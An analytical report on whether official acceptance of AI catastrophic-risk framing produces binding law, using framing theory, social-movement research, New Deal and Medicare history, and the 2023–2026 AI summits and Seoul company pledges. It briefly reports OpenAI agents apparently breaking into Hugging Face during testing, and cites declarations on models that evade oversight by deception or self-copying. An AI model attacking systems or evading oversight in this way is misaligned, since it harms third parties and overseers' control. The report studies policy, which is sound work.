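# Does regulators' acceptance of AI safety framings lead to binding rules?

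## What it means to accept a risk frame, and what makes a rule binding

AI safety is the field of research and policy that aims to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence. Part of it concerns frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the limit of current capability. Such a model could contribute to a catastrophe, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon, disabling critical infrastructure or escaping human control. For a long time, only a small circle of researchers and donors had this concern. Since 2023, presidents, ministers and legislators in many countries have voiced it too. Governments have held summits about it, founded institutes to study it and, in some places, passed laws that bind the companies that build the models.

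Officials have made more speeches about the dangers of AI than laws to address them. Finding out whether accepting the danger leads to binding rules requires separate definitions of "acceptance" and "binding". "Regulator" here means any official or public body that can make, propose, sign, veto or enforce rules, including a governor with a veto and an agency with inspectors.

### The parts of a frame

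The most widely used definition of a frame comes from *Framing*, a 1993 article by the political scientist Robert Entman. He defines framing an issue as selecting some aspects of it and making them prominent in a way that promotes a definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgement and a remedy. One sentence can promote several of these. A text can also omit some of them, which is important for AI.

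The safety frame describes advanced AI as something that could cause catastrophic harm, which its developers must prevent. It competes with four other frames in policy debate, though people often hold more than one. Suppose everyone agrees that a company has trained a model that can find unknown security flaws in widely used software. What they think should be done about it will depend on the frame they use.

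| Frame | Problem | Cause | Judgement | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | Attacks on a scale that nobody can contain, and later models that act outside human control | Developers build capability faster than they learn to control it | Whoever creates the danger must prevent it | Compulsory testing, tight security, incident reports, a power to stop a release |
| National security | Hostile states or criminals obtain the capability | Poor security at the companies, and a government that learns of new models too late | Defence of the country outranks commercial freedom | Government access and testing, export controls, use of the model by the country's own defenders |
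| Present harms and rights | Hospitals, small firms and private people suffer breaches now | Concentrated corporate power and weak accountability | The people who bear the harm had no say in it | Liability, privacy enforcement, a right to refuse harmful systems |
| Race with China | A Chinese developer gets there first | Domestic rules and shortages slow domestic firms | Falling behind is worse than the flaws | Fewer rules, more power stations and data centres |
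| Capture or hype | The company overstates what its model can do | Fear attracts customers and justifies rules that burden smaller rivals | Warnings from a seller deserve suspicion | Independent checks, no licensing, protection for openly released models |

Regulatory capture, in the last row, means that an industry turns regulation to its own benefit. White House officials have since accused AI companies of this by name.

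Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compared three such positions by reading one manifesto-style text for each. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects a misaligned superintelligence to wipe out humanity, calls for an international effort to halt AI development or regulate it strictly. The investor Marc Andreessen treats regulation as an obstacle to growth that he says would benefit everybody. The Distributed AI Research Institute puts marginalised communities first and defends refusing harmful systems even when they are technically feasible. Texts by committed advocates make the positions look more clear-cut than they do in a legislature, and Oldenburg and Papyshev call their analysis a snapshot. Still, the comparison shows that an advocate's remedy follows closely from the problem they choose to address.

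The link between frame and remedy is looser among officials, because people with different frames can support the same remedy. A senator who fears a catastrophe and one who fears a foreign intelligence service can both vote for government testing of new models, so their votes are weak evidence of which frame either holds. Their public statements also need careful reading, as the behaviour of American employers in the 1930s shows.

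### Accepting the problem without the remedy

An official who agrees that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe has accepted one part of the safety frame. The official may still disagree with campaigners about the cause, blaming malicious users rather than developers, or about whether benefits such as new medicines justify the risk. Even an official who agrees with campaigners on all three points may prefer a research budget, a voluntary code or an existing liability law to a new statute.

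A government can talk about "risk" without deciding how much of it is tolerable or doing the rest of what risk-based regulation requires. In *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025), Fry draws on the regulation scholars Julia Black and Robert Baldwin, who hold that any risk-based regulator must define to whom or what the risk exists, decide how much risk is tolerable, assess the risk, sort it into categories, and tie those categories to institutions and resources.

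It can also finish all five and end up with lighter rules than it started with. Fry recounts that risk-based regulation became popular in Britain in the 1990s in response to perceived over-regulation. It appealed because regulators could concentrate on the worst cases and leave everyone else alone. Some scholars treat risk as a "regulatory rhetoric" that officials use to justify their choices, and Fry suggests that this may explain why European meat regulators took up the approach after the mad cow disease scandal.

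Frontier AI adds a further difficulty because, Fry argues, some AI technologies present deep uncertainty, in which nobody can calculate the probability or the size of the harm. A legislator may then accept that catastrophe is possible and still have no number on which to base a threshold. Campaigners agree that catastrophe is possible but argue that this makes it unwise to wait for a number.

Governments that describe AI in the same way can still choose different policies. Oldenburg and Papyshev cite work by Bareis and Katzenbach on policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments described AI as inevitable and disruptive and concluded that the state had to lead, but their plans differed with their politics, culture and economies.

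### Recognition and results

In *The Politics of Environmental Discourse* (1995), the Dutch political scientist Maarten Hajer studied how Britain and the Netherlands argued about acid rain and distinguished two conditions. Structuration occurs when people have to use a discourse's terms to be credible. Institutionalisation occurs when people have built the discourse into organisations, policies and routine practice. The first can happen without the second. For example, a minister may learn to speak fluently about a danger while the department keeps working as it did before.

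However, Hajer's second condition is too broad for this question because it covers both research institutes and criminal statutes. If a statute counts as proof that officials have accepted a frame, then acceptance and law will always coincide, and the claim that one leads to the other becomes true by definition. This report therefore has to count institutions that study or advise separately from binding rules.

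The sociologist William Gamson made that kind of separation in *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), a study of 53 American "challenging groups" active between 1800 and 1945. The groups included the National Urban League, the Tobacco Night Riders and the Steel Workers' Organizing Committee. For each group, Gamson asked whether at least one of its antagonists came to accept it as a legitimate spokesman for the interests it claimed to represent, and whether the people it spoke for gained new advantages during the challenge or afterward.

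*The outcomes of social movements* (Giugni 1994) lists Gamson's four outcomes, which depend on whether a group won acceptance and whether it won advantages. In Gamson's count, 20 groups won both, which he called a full response. Five won acceptance but no advantages, which he called co-optation. Six won advantages although their antagonists never accepted them. Gamson called this preemption, but "gains without acceptance" avoids confusion with the American legal term for federal law overriding state law. The other 22 groups won neither, which he called collapse.

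Twenty of the 25 accepted groups gained something, compared with 6 of the 28 others. Tilly reported these rates, 80 and 21 per cent, in *From Mobilization to Revolution* (1978). This strong association counts against the view that official recognition is worthless. Still, five accepted groups gained nothing except recognition, and six groups gained something without it.

The figures cannot show whether acceptance produced the gains. They don't include dates, so the gains may have come first. An employer who has lost a strike, for example, may concede higher wages and then recognise the union because there is no longer any point in refusing. The organisation's strength might also have produced both. Giugni reports further objections from Gamson's critics: trade unions made up a large part of the sample, one group's success may have depended on another's, and forces outside the groups could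 have decided the result.

Jack Goldstone made the sharpest challenge in 1980, when he reanalysed Gamson's data. He found that organisation and tactics had no effect on success and argued that broad national crises mattered far more. *Was It Worth the Effort?* (Giugni 1998) reports that several other reanalyses mostly supported Gamson. The dispute was about why groups succeed, and it left Gamson's account of the link between acceptance and gains largely unchanged.

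The analogy with AI is also limited because Gamson recorded whether organisations were accepted, while the question here is whether a description is accepted. His challengers also usually faced opponents who disliked their message, whereas the safety frame has had public support from the heads of leading AI companies, the people a rule would bind. Their support may make co-optation a larger danger, or it may make binding rules easier to achieve because resistance is weaker, and Gamson's numbers can't be used to tell which is more likely.

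### Two scales

Acceptance has three levels. A regulator *rejects* the safety frame by denying the danger or refusing to treat it as a reason for policy. JD Vance, the American vice-president, did so in February 2025 when he told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. A regulator *accepts it in words* by stating that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm, as 28 countries and the European Union did in the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023. A regulator *accepts it in institutions* by basing a body, budget or programme on it. The clearest example is Britain's AI Safety Institute, which the government set up in November 2023 to test frontier models.

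At the third level, the institution has to rest on this frame in particular. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) found that 31 American states had created committees on AI and that 18 of these committees had published at least one report. Nearly all of that activity falls outside the third level, because the committees dealt with AI in general. Their reports put benefits ahead of risks, and the paper describes the passages on risk as mostly cursory. It also cites a finding by Parinandi and others that states with such committees were more likely to pass consumer protection laws on AI. The committees may have helped, or legislatures that already meant to act may have been more likely to set them up.

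The binding scale has six levels.

| Level | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No developer has promised or owes anything | The Bletchley Declaration, taken by itself |
| Voluntary pledge | Companies promise, and no law punishes a breach | The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at Seoul in May 2024 |
| Bill proposed | A legislator has introduced a text that has not become law | California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024 |
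| Law enacted | The text is law and its duties have yet to begin | New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Law in force | The duties apply | California's SB 53, since 1 January 2026 |
| Law enforced | An authority has used the law against a named party | The Italian data protection authority's order of March 2023 against OpenAI over ChatGPT |

The table includes the Italian order as an example of enforcement, although the order rested on privacy law and was unrelated to catastrophic risk. The authority named a company, which took its service offline in Italy until it had made changes.

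A higher level on this scale means only that a measure is closer to compulsion. Not every measure moves up the scale. A pledge can help bring about a law by showing that companies are able to comply. It can also weaken the demand for a law, an effect called displacement, because legislators can point to the pledge and say that the problem is already being handled.

### Codifying and constraining rules

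Two laws can both be in force but differ greatly in how much they change. A *codifying* rule mostly requires what the leading developers already do. For example, a statute that orders developers to publish documents on how they test for dangerous capabilities is codifying if the leading developers already publish them. A *constraining* rule requires developers to do something they otherwise would not do, such as holding back a finished model until an outside auditor approves it.

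Codifying rules matter because a company can quickly withdraw a voluntary policy, but not once the policy is law. A rule that codifies the practice of three leading firms may also constrain a fourth that never adopted it. A rule's classification can change even if its text doesn't, since a duty that places no burden on developers today may place a heavy one on them when competition tightens. Whether a rule counts as codifying therefore depends on what developers were doing at the date of assessment.

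If officials who accept the safety frame only write rules that codify what companies already do, the source of the law may be company practice rather than the officials' acceptance of the frame.

### Would the rule have come anyway?

Regulators' acceptance of a risk frame explains a rule only if the acceptance came first and the rule would not have been adopted without it.

Dates usually show whether a rule came before or after regulators accepted a frame. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, two years before most heads of government said anything about catastrophic AI. Fry's list of practices that the Act prohibits includes social scoring, the untargeted scraping of facial images and the inference of emotions at work and in schools. Those prohibitions reflect the rights frame, and Oldenburg and Papyshev credit scholars of present harms with informing the Act. A binding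 AI law can therefore exist without the safety frame. That frame could have influenced only the parts that legislators added later, so the test has to apply to single provisions as well as to whole statutes.

It is much harder to establish what would have happened otherwise. Giugni gives the example of the Brent Spar, an oil rig that Shell planned to destroy in 1995. Greenpeace called a boycott, sales fell, and Shell gave up the plan. Even here, where the boycott looks like the obvious cause, we can't rule out in advance that a third party, such as a politician, changed the company's mind.

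Laws can have many causes. In *Protest and Opportunities*, Kolb names interest groups, public opinion, the mass media and political parties as forces that act alongside any movement. He says that a correlation is not enough and that one must spell out the steps by which an activity led to a political change. For AI rules, evidence of those steps would be a sponsor who took up a bill because of the danger, a clause that makes sense only if catastrophe is possible, or a neighbouring state that faced the same pressures but passed no law because its regulators had not accepted the risk frame. Evidence against a causal role for acceptance would be that rival frames alone could have won a majority, or that companies wanted the law for their own reasons.

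Kolb also warns that scholars prefer to study successes. A fair answer must therefore include places where officials accepted the frame but no law followed. He adds that findings can depend on how influence is measured. Two studies of the American civil rights movement disagreed about whether protest influenced equal employment law; one had counted the sponsors of bills and the other had scored how comprehensive the bills were. Fixed scales help avoid this problem, but they are somewhat crude.

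### Three events

Goldstone's argument about national crises suggests focusing events as another rival explanation. A focusing event is a sudden, visible event that moves an issue up the political agenda. Three events recur in the history of AI rules, though the first was only a text.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The leading AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In Entman's terms, the statement defines a problem and judges its importance, but gives no cause or remedy. Leaving these out probably helped to collect signatures, and it also meant that a government could endorse the whole statement without committing itself to legislation.

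In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and gave only selected organisations access to it. The hypothetical fact behind the five frames was now real. Much of the early evidence came from Anthropic itself, so one could still suspect hype.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, was broken into in July 2026. In its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI found that its own agents, AI systems that act with some independence, had probably carried out the attack while being tested. Hugging Face, the victim, had disclosed the attack before OpenAI identified the source. METR, an outside evaluation group, also published an investigation in August 2026, which estimated that about 700 agents took part.

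The governors of California and New York signed SB 53 and the RAISE Act in 2025, so neither event of 2026 can have caused their enactment, though both may affect how the authorities enforce them. The influences on a rule first proposed after July 2026 are harder to separate. By then, officials had been warning of the danger for three years and had just seen an instance of it, so the dates alone cannot show how much each influenced the rule.

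## Reading real positions from public ones: American employers and the Social Security Act of 1935

A company that supports a law binding its own industry may want the law, or it may expect something worse if it opposes it. Political scientists have long disagreed about which was true of American employers who supported the Social Security Act. The case is useful because the archives are open and include private explanations from some of the people involved of why they took their public positions.

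The Act set up national old-age insurance, financed by a payroll tax on employers and workers, and left the states little choice but to create unemployment insurance. President Franklin Roosevelt signed it on 14 August 1935. According to *The Birth Of Social Security* in American Heritage, he called it a cornerstone in a structure that was "by no means complete", so employers had to think about future laws as well as this one.

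The National Association of Manufacturers (NAM) opposed the bill from the beginning. The Chamber of Commerce, the other large business organisation, negotiated at first, but in May 1935 it rejected the cautious position of its president, Henry Harriman, and opposed the bill too. A few executives of large firms nevertheless advised the government on the bill, and by 1950 business had largely stopped resisting the programme's growth. Scholars disagree about what to infer from the executives' involvement and the later decline in resistance.

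### The argument that business interests shaped the Act

Many scholars blamed the slow growth of the American welfare state on weak unions and a weak left. The political scientist Peter Swenson (2004), in *Varieties of Capitalist Interests*, points out that this leaves the 1930s unexplained, because Democrats who depended on capitalists for money then passed landmark social insurance. He had already offered an answer in *Arranged Alliance* (1997). It has four premises:

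1. Some large firms already paid for pensions or other benefits and competed with firms that did not. A tax on all employers would raise the costs of their cheaper rivals.
2. Executives of such firms let the reformers know what kind of law they could live with.
3. The reformers had seen employers fight earlier reforms and then accept them. They therefore discounted the protests of business organisations and designed an Act that many employers would later support.
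4. Many employers did later support it.

Swenson concludes that business interests had a decisive influence on the Act, although few businesses lobbied for it. He accepts that the pressure for reform came from elections and mass movements, and that much of the business world opposed the bill in 1935. In his account, the reformers expected an alliance of employers and workers to protect the Act once the emergency and the popular pressure that came with it had passed.

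Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson (2002), in *Business Power and Social Policy*, review his evidence in order to dispute it. Five employers sat on the Advisory Council to the cabinet committee that drafted the bill, and J. Douglas Brown, who helped write the old-age provisions, recalled that their support had encouraged wavering members of the committee. L. C. Morrow testified at the Senate hearings that industry favoured the aims of social security, based on an informal survey of 24 industries. Edwin Witte, the Act's chief architect, wrote that violent opposition from either management or labour would probably mean trouble later. After the Act passed, a NAM representative testified for the 1939 amendments, which made benefits more generous, and in the 1940s the Chamber asked Congress to cover more people.

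Some of this evidence looks weaker in context. Morrow ended his testimony by asking for "very slow action" on the bill. Witte, in the same statement where he worried about trouble, wrote that Congress would very probably pass unemployment insurance "whether a single employer is for it or not". The sociologist G. William Domhoff, working from newer archival sources, still rejects the view that the business leaders who supported the Act were minor characters. But even if they were important, it remains to be shown that they preferred the Act to no Act.

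### The argument from strategic accommodation

Hacker and Pierson explain most of the support as strategic accommodation, which means publicly supporting a measure because a worse one seems likely otherwise. They assume that people consider what others will do when choosing a public position. An endorsement therefore shows which of the remaining options someone likes best, but not whether they would have preferred no law at all.

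Employers feared some of the options remaining in 1935 more than the bill. A mass movement led by Francis Townsend was demanding pensions for the old. When Witte had to win over senators who were wavering on old-age insurance, he warned them that the alternative would be worse rather than dwelling on the plan's merits.

The argument also assumes that employers had lost the power to block legislation altogether. Before the Depression, the states controlled social policy, and their politicians feared that firms would invest elsewhere if costs rose. Hacker and Pierson call this influence structural power because it works even when no firm lobbies. No state passed old-age, health or unemployment insurance before 1929. Six states had pension laws by then, but only about 1,000 people nationwide received old-age assistance.

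The Depression weakened that power in three ways. Investment had already collapsed, so the threat to withdraw it frightened politicians less. Lawmaking moved to Washington, and a firm can't escape a federal tax by crossing a state line. The 1932 election gave the Democrats a majority of 311 to 116 in the House, which deprived business of its main political allies.

Hacker and Pierson add that employers had shown little interest in such a law while they could still prevent it. In the early 1920s Marion Folsom of Eastman Kodak, later one of the five employers on the Advisory Council, argued that government unemployment insurance would almost inevitably turn into a dole. He later estimated that even in 1935 "only about five per cent of employers" favored anything like Social Security. Folsom supported the Act, so he had little reason to understate how many other employers did.

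Finally, the sympathetic employers often explained their position by saying that legislation was inevitable. Folsom criticised the Chamber for fighting the Act, arguing that legislation was coming anyway. Robert Lund, the chairman of NAM, was blunter when he spoke privately to a group of employers in October 1934 and asked them not to repeat what he said. He told them that the members of a business council advising the Commerce Department almost unanimously thought they should oppose unemployment insurance, yet "their disposition is to support something which they themselves don't believe in."

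Employers also failed to get changes they requested, which counts against the idea that they were in control. All five employers on the Advisory Council backed a different federal financing plan for unemployment insurance and wanted workers to contribute to the insurance. The drafting committee refused both requests. Insurance lobbyists, with a list of more than 100 supporting employers, sought the Clark amendment, which would have exempted firms with their own pension plans. The Senate adopted the amendment but dropped it when Roosevelt and the House opposed it.

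Southern employers got more of what they wanted, because southern Democrats held powerful positions in Congress. Congress removed agricultural and domestic workers from the social insurance programmes, partly for administrative reasons, which excluded three-fifths of black Americans. A group can therefore influence the text of a law it would have preferred to stop.

### Evidence that could separate the two accounts

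The timing of employers' support is an obvious clue to their real positions. The Swedish sociologist Walter Korpi divided the participants in such disputes into protagonists, who push for a reform from the start; consenters, who agree to it after others have made it likely; and antagonists, who keep opposing it. American employers were protagonists of workers' compensation. In a NAM survey of 25,000 employers in 1910, 95 per cent favoured automatic compensation for industrial accidents, which would spare them unpredictable lawsuits. On Social Security, Folsom looks like a consenter and NAM, at least until 1935, like an antagonist.

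Timing is an imperfect guide in this case, though, because the Depression may have changed what employers wanted while also reducing their power to get it. Support that appeared after 1929 fits either explanation. Research has not always separated preferences from power. Thomas Paster, in *Bringing Power Back In*, finds that since the 1990s scholars have shifted from studying the power of business to studying its preferences, and have neglected power as a result.

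Private papers are better evidence when they compare the public position with the one people would have preferred to take, as Lund's remarks do. Those remarks are hard to reconcile with secret support for the law, but they describe only one council and one part of the bill.

Conduct after the threat has passed is hard to interpret. In a 1939 *Fortune* survey, 57.9 per cent of executives wanted to modify Social Security, 24.3 per cent wanted to keep it and 17.3 per cent wanted to repeal it. The low support for repeal therefore doesn't show that most executives accepted the programme as it stood. Smaller employers were more willing to keep it than larger ones, the opposite of what one would expect if large firms had been the Act's natural supporters. *Fortune* used hand-picked samples, so these figures are only a rough guide.

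Some later business support for Social Security was also meant to restrict it. Business backed the 1939 amendments chiefly to shrink the programme's reserve fund, which conservatives feared would pay for larger benefits. After the Second World War the Chamber proposed to cover all old people, but also to abolish the reserve and pay a minimum benefit lower than public assistance in nearly every locality. The proposal failed because the Eisenhower administration took no interest in it. Klein (2020), in *The Politics of Economy Security*, describes a similar pattern in labour relations, where corporations fought to cut the links between workers and the state from the start of the post-war settlement with the unions.

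Other employers did change their minds. Firms found they could count the public pension towards what they had promised their own retirees, so a higher public benefit saved them money. The insurance consultant behind the Clark amendment later saw his business boom and admitted that he had never made such a mistake in his life. His opposition had been sincere, but he had misjudged his own interests. A law can change what firms want, so their contentment with the Act in 1950 is poor evidence of what they wanted in 1935.

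Hacker and Pierson's account of the Act's passage is more convincing than Swenson's. His argument depends on reformers having designed the law around future business support, and there is little direct evidence that they did. He is more convincing about why the Act lasted, since employers who profited from it had less reason to attack it.

### The same problem in 1965

Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for people over 65, offers a clearer test. David Broockman (2012) chose it in *The "Problem of Preferences"* because the politics changed suddenly while the economy did not. In November 1964 the Democrats won a landslide that made some version of Medicare almost certain to pass. Businesses that had come to want such a programme should have shown signs of it before the election, whereas businesses accommodating themselves to defeat should have changed their position just afterwards.

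Broockman searched the papers of the National Association of Manufacturers (NAM), the US Chamber of Commerce and leading members of Congress. As late as September 1964, NAM was telling its field staff to get as many businesses as possible to write to Congress against any programme like Medicare. Within weeks of the November election, NAM officials met executives of large companies and counted only two dependable opponents of Medicare on the House committee in charge. They decided to support a more limited plan by a Republican ally, John Byrnes. A poll in January 1965 still found NAM's members almost unanimously opposed to Medicare in any form.

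The change appears even in the testimony of a single witness. In January 1964 Leslie Dikovics, who spoke for the Council of State Chambers of Commerce, told Congress that a "substantial portion of the aged are already covered". In May 1965 he supported "full and complete medical care" for old people who could not afford it. A reader who saw only the second statement would take him for a supporter of reform.

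Private letters can mislead in the same way. In February 1965 M. E. Feary of NAM wrote to Byrnes, listing five features of Byrnes's plan that industry could strongly support. Swenson took the letter as a sign that business interests had shifted. Broockman points out that all five were advantages over the administration's bill, and that Feary never compared the plan with having no programme. Feary had no need to, since he and Byrnes both knew that something would pass.

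Byrnes's position was equally strategic. In 1962 he had urged fellow Republicans to say that a federal programme was unnecessary, and in January 1965 he told them that "opposition to Medicare is not enough". He expected his alternative to fail. Instead Wilbur Mills, the committee's chairman, combined it with the administration's hospital insurance and a plan for the poor that the American Medical Association had promoted as a rival. Byrnes's proposal became the part of Medicare that pays doctors' bills. So a position adopted for tactical reasons can still become law. Byrnes's case also shows that an official can accept a problem because he expects a law, so the acceptance is not necessarily what brought the law about.

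Broockman recommends comparing what the same person says at different times and to different audiences. Mills, for instance, defended his record on Medicare to civic clubs but never claimed credit for it to chambers of commerce, even after it passed. Korpi's test of who acted first is less reliable. In 1960 doctors and business groups promoted a small programme of medical aid for the poor to prevent Medicare. Korpi's test would class them as protagonists of that programme, although they would have preferred no programme at all.

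Swenson's 2018 reply, *Misrepresented Interests*, argues that scholars infer too much about business opinion from national associations' official positions and wrongly dismiss signs of support for moderate reform. Broockman had already conceded part of this point, noting that the firms that join such associations may not represent all firms. Broockman's evidence is strong on what NAM and the Chamber did but weaker on what any particular company thought.

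### How much a statement should change one's mind

Public opposition can also mislead, because an actor who wants a law may attack it to get better terms. Swenson compares this to haggling over a car, where a buyer who shows enthusiasm loses the discount. Broockman gives the example of liberal Democrats in Congress who threatened to vote against the Affordable Care Act of 2010 unless it included a public insurance option, though they preferred the Act to the existing system.

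An employer who asks for changes to a bill may want to bargain or to defeat it, and the request alone proves little. The employer's response to a concession can sometimes show which, since one who was bargaining should support the bill after getting the change. In 1935 business representatives often praised the idea of social security, attacked the "details" and asked for delay, and Witte believed they meant to defeat most or all of the bill.

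An invented example shows how much weight different statements deserve. Suppose that 100 of 200 firms want a certain bill and the other 100 would rather have no bill. Before a firm has spoken, the chance that it wants the bill is 50 per cent. Now suppose that 95 of the supporters and 70 of the opponents say they favour "sensible regulation". Of the 165 firms that say this, 95 want the bill, or about 58 per cent. The statement raises the estimate only slightly because most firms on both sides find it convenient to say.

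Suppose instead that 50 of the supporters and 5 of the opponents endorse the actual text before the vote, while the outcome is still uncertain. Of these 55 firms, 50 want the bill, so an endorsement raises the estimate to about 91 per cent. The endorsement is therefore a costly signal, an act that an actor would rarely take unless it held the position expressed. Silence is weaker evidence, since 50 of the 145 firms that endorse nothing, or about 34 per cent, also want the bill.

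The same endorsement is weaker evidence of real support once passage looks certain, because opponents then have a reason to join in. If 80 supporters and 60 opponents endorse the text, the estimated chance that an endorser really supports it rises only to about 57 per cent. Public opposition can also be misleading. If 60 opponents attack the bill and 20 supporters do so to get better terms, a quarter of the firms attacking it want it to pass.

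### A ranking of evidence for the AI cases

AI companies rarely publish their internal papers, so evidence like Lund's remarks will usually be missing. The kinds of evidence below run roughly from weakest to strongest. A position taken before a law looked likely deserves more weight than the same position taken afterwards.

1. **General statements.** Supporters and opponents can both call for sensible rules at almost no cost.
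2. **Letters on named clauses.** These commit a company to something that others can check against the text, as AI companies' letters on California's bills did. They may still compare the bill only with a worse one.
3. **Requested amendments.** These show which duties a company most wants to avoid. They reveal more if the company gets its changes and then has to decide whether to support the bill.
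4. **Trade-association lobbying.** A company can sound friendly in public while its association works against a bill. The association's position is good evidence about organised industry but weaker evidence about any one member, who may disagree with it.
5. **Money spent.** Spending to defeat a bill or its sponsor is expensive and hard to explain away, which makes election spending by AI interests worth examining. Routine donations count for less, because American political committees give more to whichever party controls Congress in order to gain access.
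6. **Conduct after enactment.** A company that tries to repeal or weaken a law after the vote probably dislikes it, since it no longer needs to bargain over whether the law will pass. If it leaves the law alone, it may approve, it may have adapted, or it may simply think that it would lose.

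## International summits and company pledges, 2023 to 2026

Governments' international agreements on frontier AI are mostly general statements. Four summits between 2023 and 2026 produced non-binding declarations. At the second, in Seoul, companies also made promises specific enough for others to judge whether they had kept them.

### Four declarations

The first summit met at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, described potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The signatories attributed this partly to poor understanding of those models, and they gave developers a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety. Their remedies were mild: research, testing and national policies that could differ from country to country. They also recommended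 a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation. The declaration therefore had all four parts of a frame, unlike the one-sentence statement on extinction published that May.

The Seoul summit of May 2024 produced the most specific warnings. The Australian government's copy of *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) describes models that could help non-state actors make chemical or biological weapons, and models with a "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", for instance by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. Ministers planned to identify thresholds at which such risks would become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France.

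The Paris summit of February 2025 set no thresholds. Signatories noted the earlier voluntary commitments and promised to keep addressing "the risks of AI to information integrity", but no longer mentioned catastrophe. The United States and Britain refused to sign. Vance warned against excessive regulation in his speech at the summit, while the British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security. A refusal to sign is therefore poor evidence that a government rejects the safetyframe.

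Safety had almost disappeared as a subject by the New Delhi summit in February 2026. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), as published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade, does not contain the words "risk" or "safety", but it contains "voluntary" ten times. A short passage on security recognises the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", and most of the rest concerns access to AI, skills, science and growth.

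| Summit | Main emphasis | Who signed | Who did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Safety, including catastrophic harm | 28 countries and the EU, among them the US, China and India; New Zealand joined later | No prominent refusal |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusivity, with "severe risks" defined | Leaders' declaration: 10 countries and the EU. Ministerial statement: 27 countries and the EU | China |
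| Paris, February 2025 | Open, inclusive and sustainable AI | 61 signatories, among them China and India | The US and Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Development and access, with a passage on security | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund in the embassy's list | None of the US, Britain, China or Russia stayed out |

The Week's *88 countries, organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) gives the Paris count, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives a later total of 91 endorsements for New Delhi. The number of signatures probably grew partly because the texts required less of signatories. China's record is consistent with this. It signed the broad declaration at Bletchley but was not among the governments in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a narrower statement from the same summit on testing models, and the law firm Freshfields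 noted its absence from the Seoul ministerial statement.

The hosts also chose different subjects. France renamed the event an "action" summit, and India wanted to discuss development. By the Paris summit, the United States had a new administration that disliked the language of safety. These changes show that a government's agreement to warn about catastrophe one year did not commit it to repeating the warning the next, though they don't show that officials had stopped believing in the danger.

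### What companies promised at Seoul

Sixteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each committed to publish a safety framework on severe risks by the Paris summit, about nine months later. Such a framework is a company's policy for finding and limiting the dangers of its models.

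Under the commitments, a company sets thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable and tests whether its models come close to them. It explains which safeguards will keep the risk below the threshold and what it will do if they fail. In the extreme case, it promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". It also agrees to assign staff and resources, to be open with the public, and to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments take part in testing.

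However, the company sets the threshold itself and judges whether a model has crossed it. It can also change its approach, as long as it publishes its reasons. No outside body can rule that the company has broken its promise.

The pledge mostly recorded existing practice for two of the leading signatories. Anthropic had published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and OpenAI its first Preparedness Framework that December. Others had to write something new, and many did. In December 2025, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by the evaluation group METR, showed that ten of the original sixteen signatories had published frameworks: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu had not. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework concerned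 AI that runs on devices. Of four companies that joined later, Magic and Nvidia had published frameworks, while 01.AI and Minimax had not.

The signatories did worse at meeting the February 2025 deadline. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, checked them just after it passed, and most had failed to meet every part of the promise, according to the group's press release in the Journal of Cyber Policy, *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025).

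Zhipu was the only Chinese developer of frontier models among the original signatories. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that the organisers approached other Chinese companies and cautions against reading their absence as a lack of interest.

A published framework can also be weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, Cohere lowest with 8, and the median was 18. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, although thresholds were central to the Seoul promise. Many frameworks used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition, so an outsider could not tell when a model had crossed a threshold.

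These criteria go beyond the Seoul text, and low scores are unsurprising in a young field. The scores also measure what companies wrote, and a company may do more or less than it promised. But a company that matched its best-performing peer on each criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so much of the shortfall can't be explained by gaps in scientific knowledge.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

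The best-known accusation of a breach concerns Google DeepMind. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a report on its safety tests. About three weeks later it published a six-page model card, a document describing how a company built and tested a model. On 28 April Google replaced it with a 17-page version that mentioned outside testers but, as TIME reported, did not name them.

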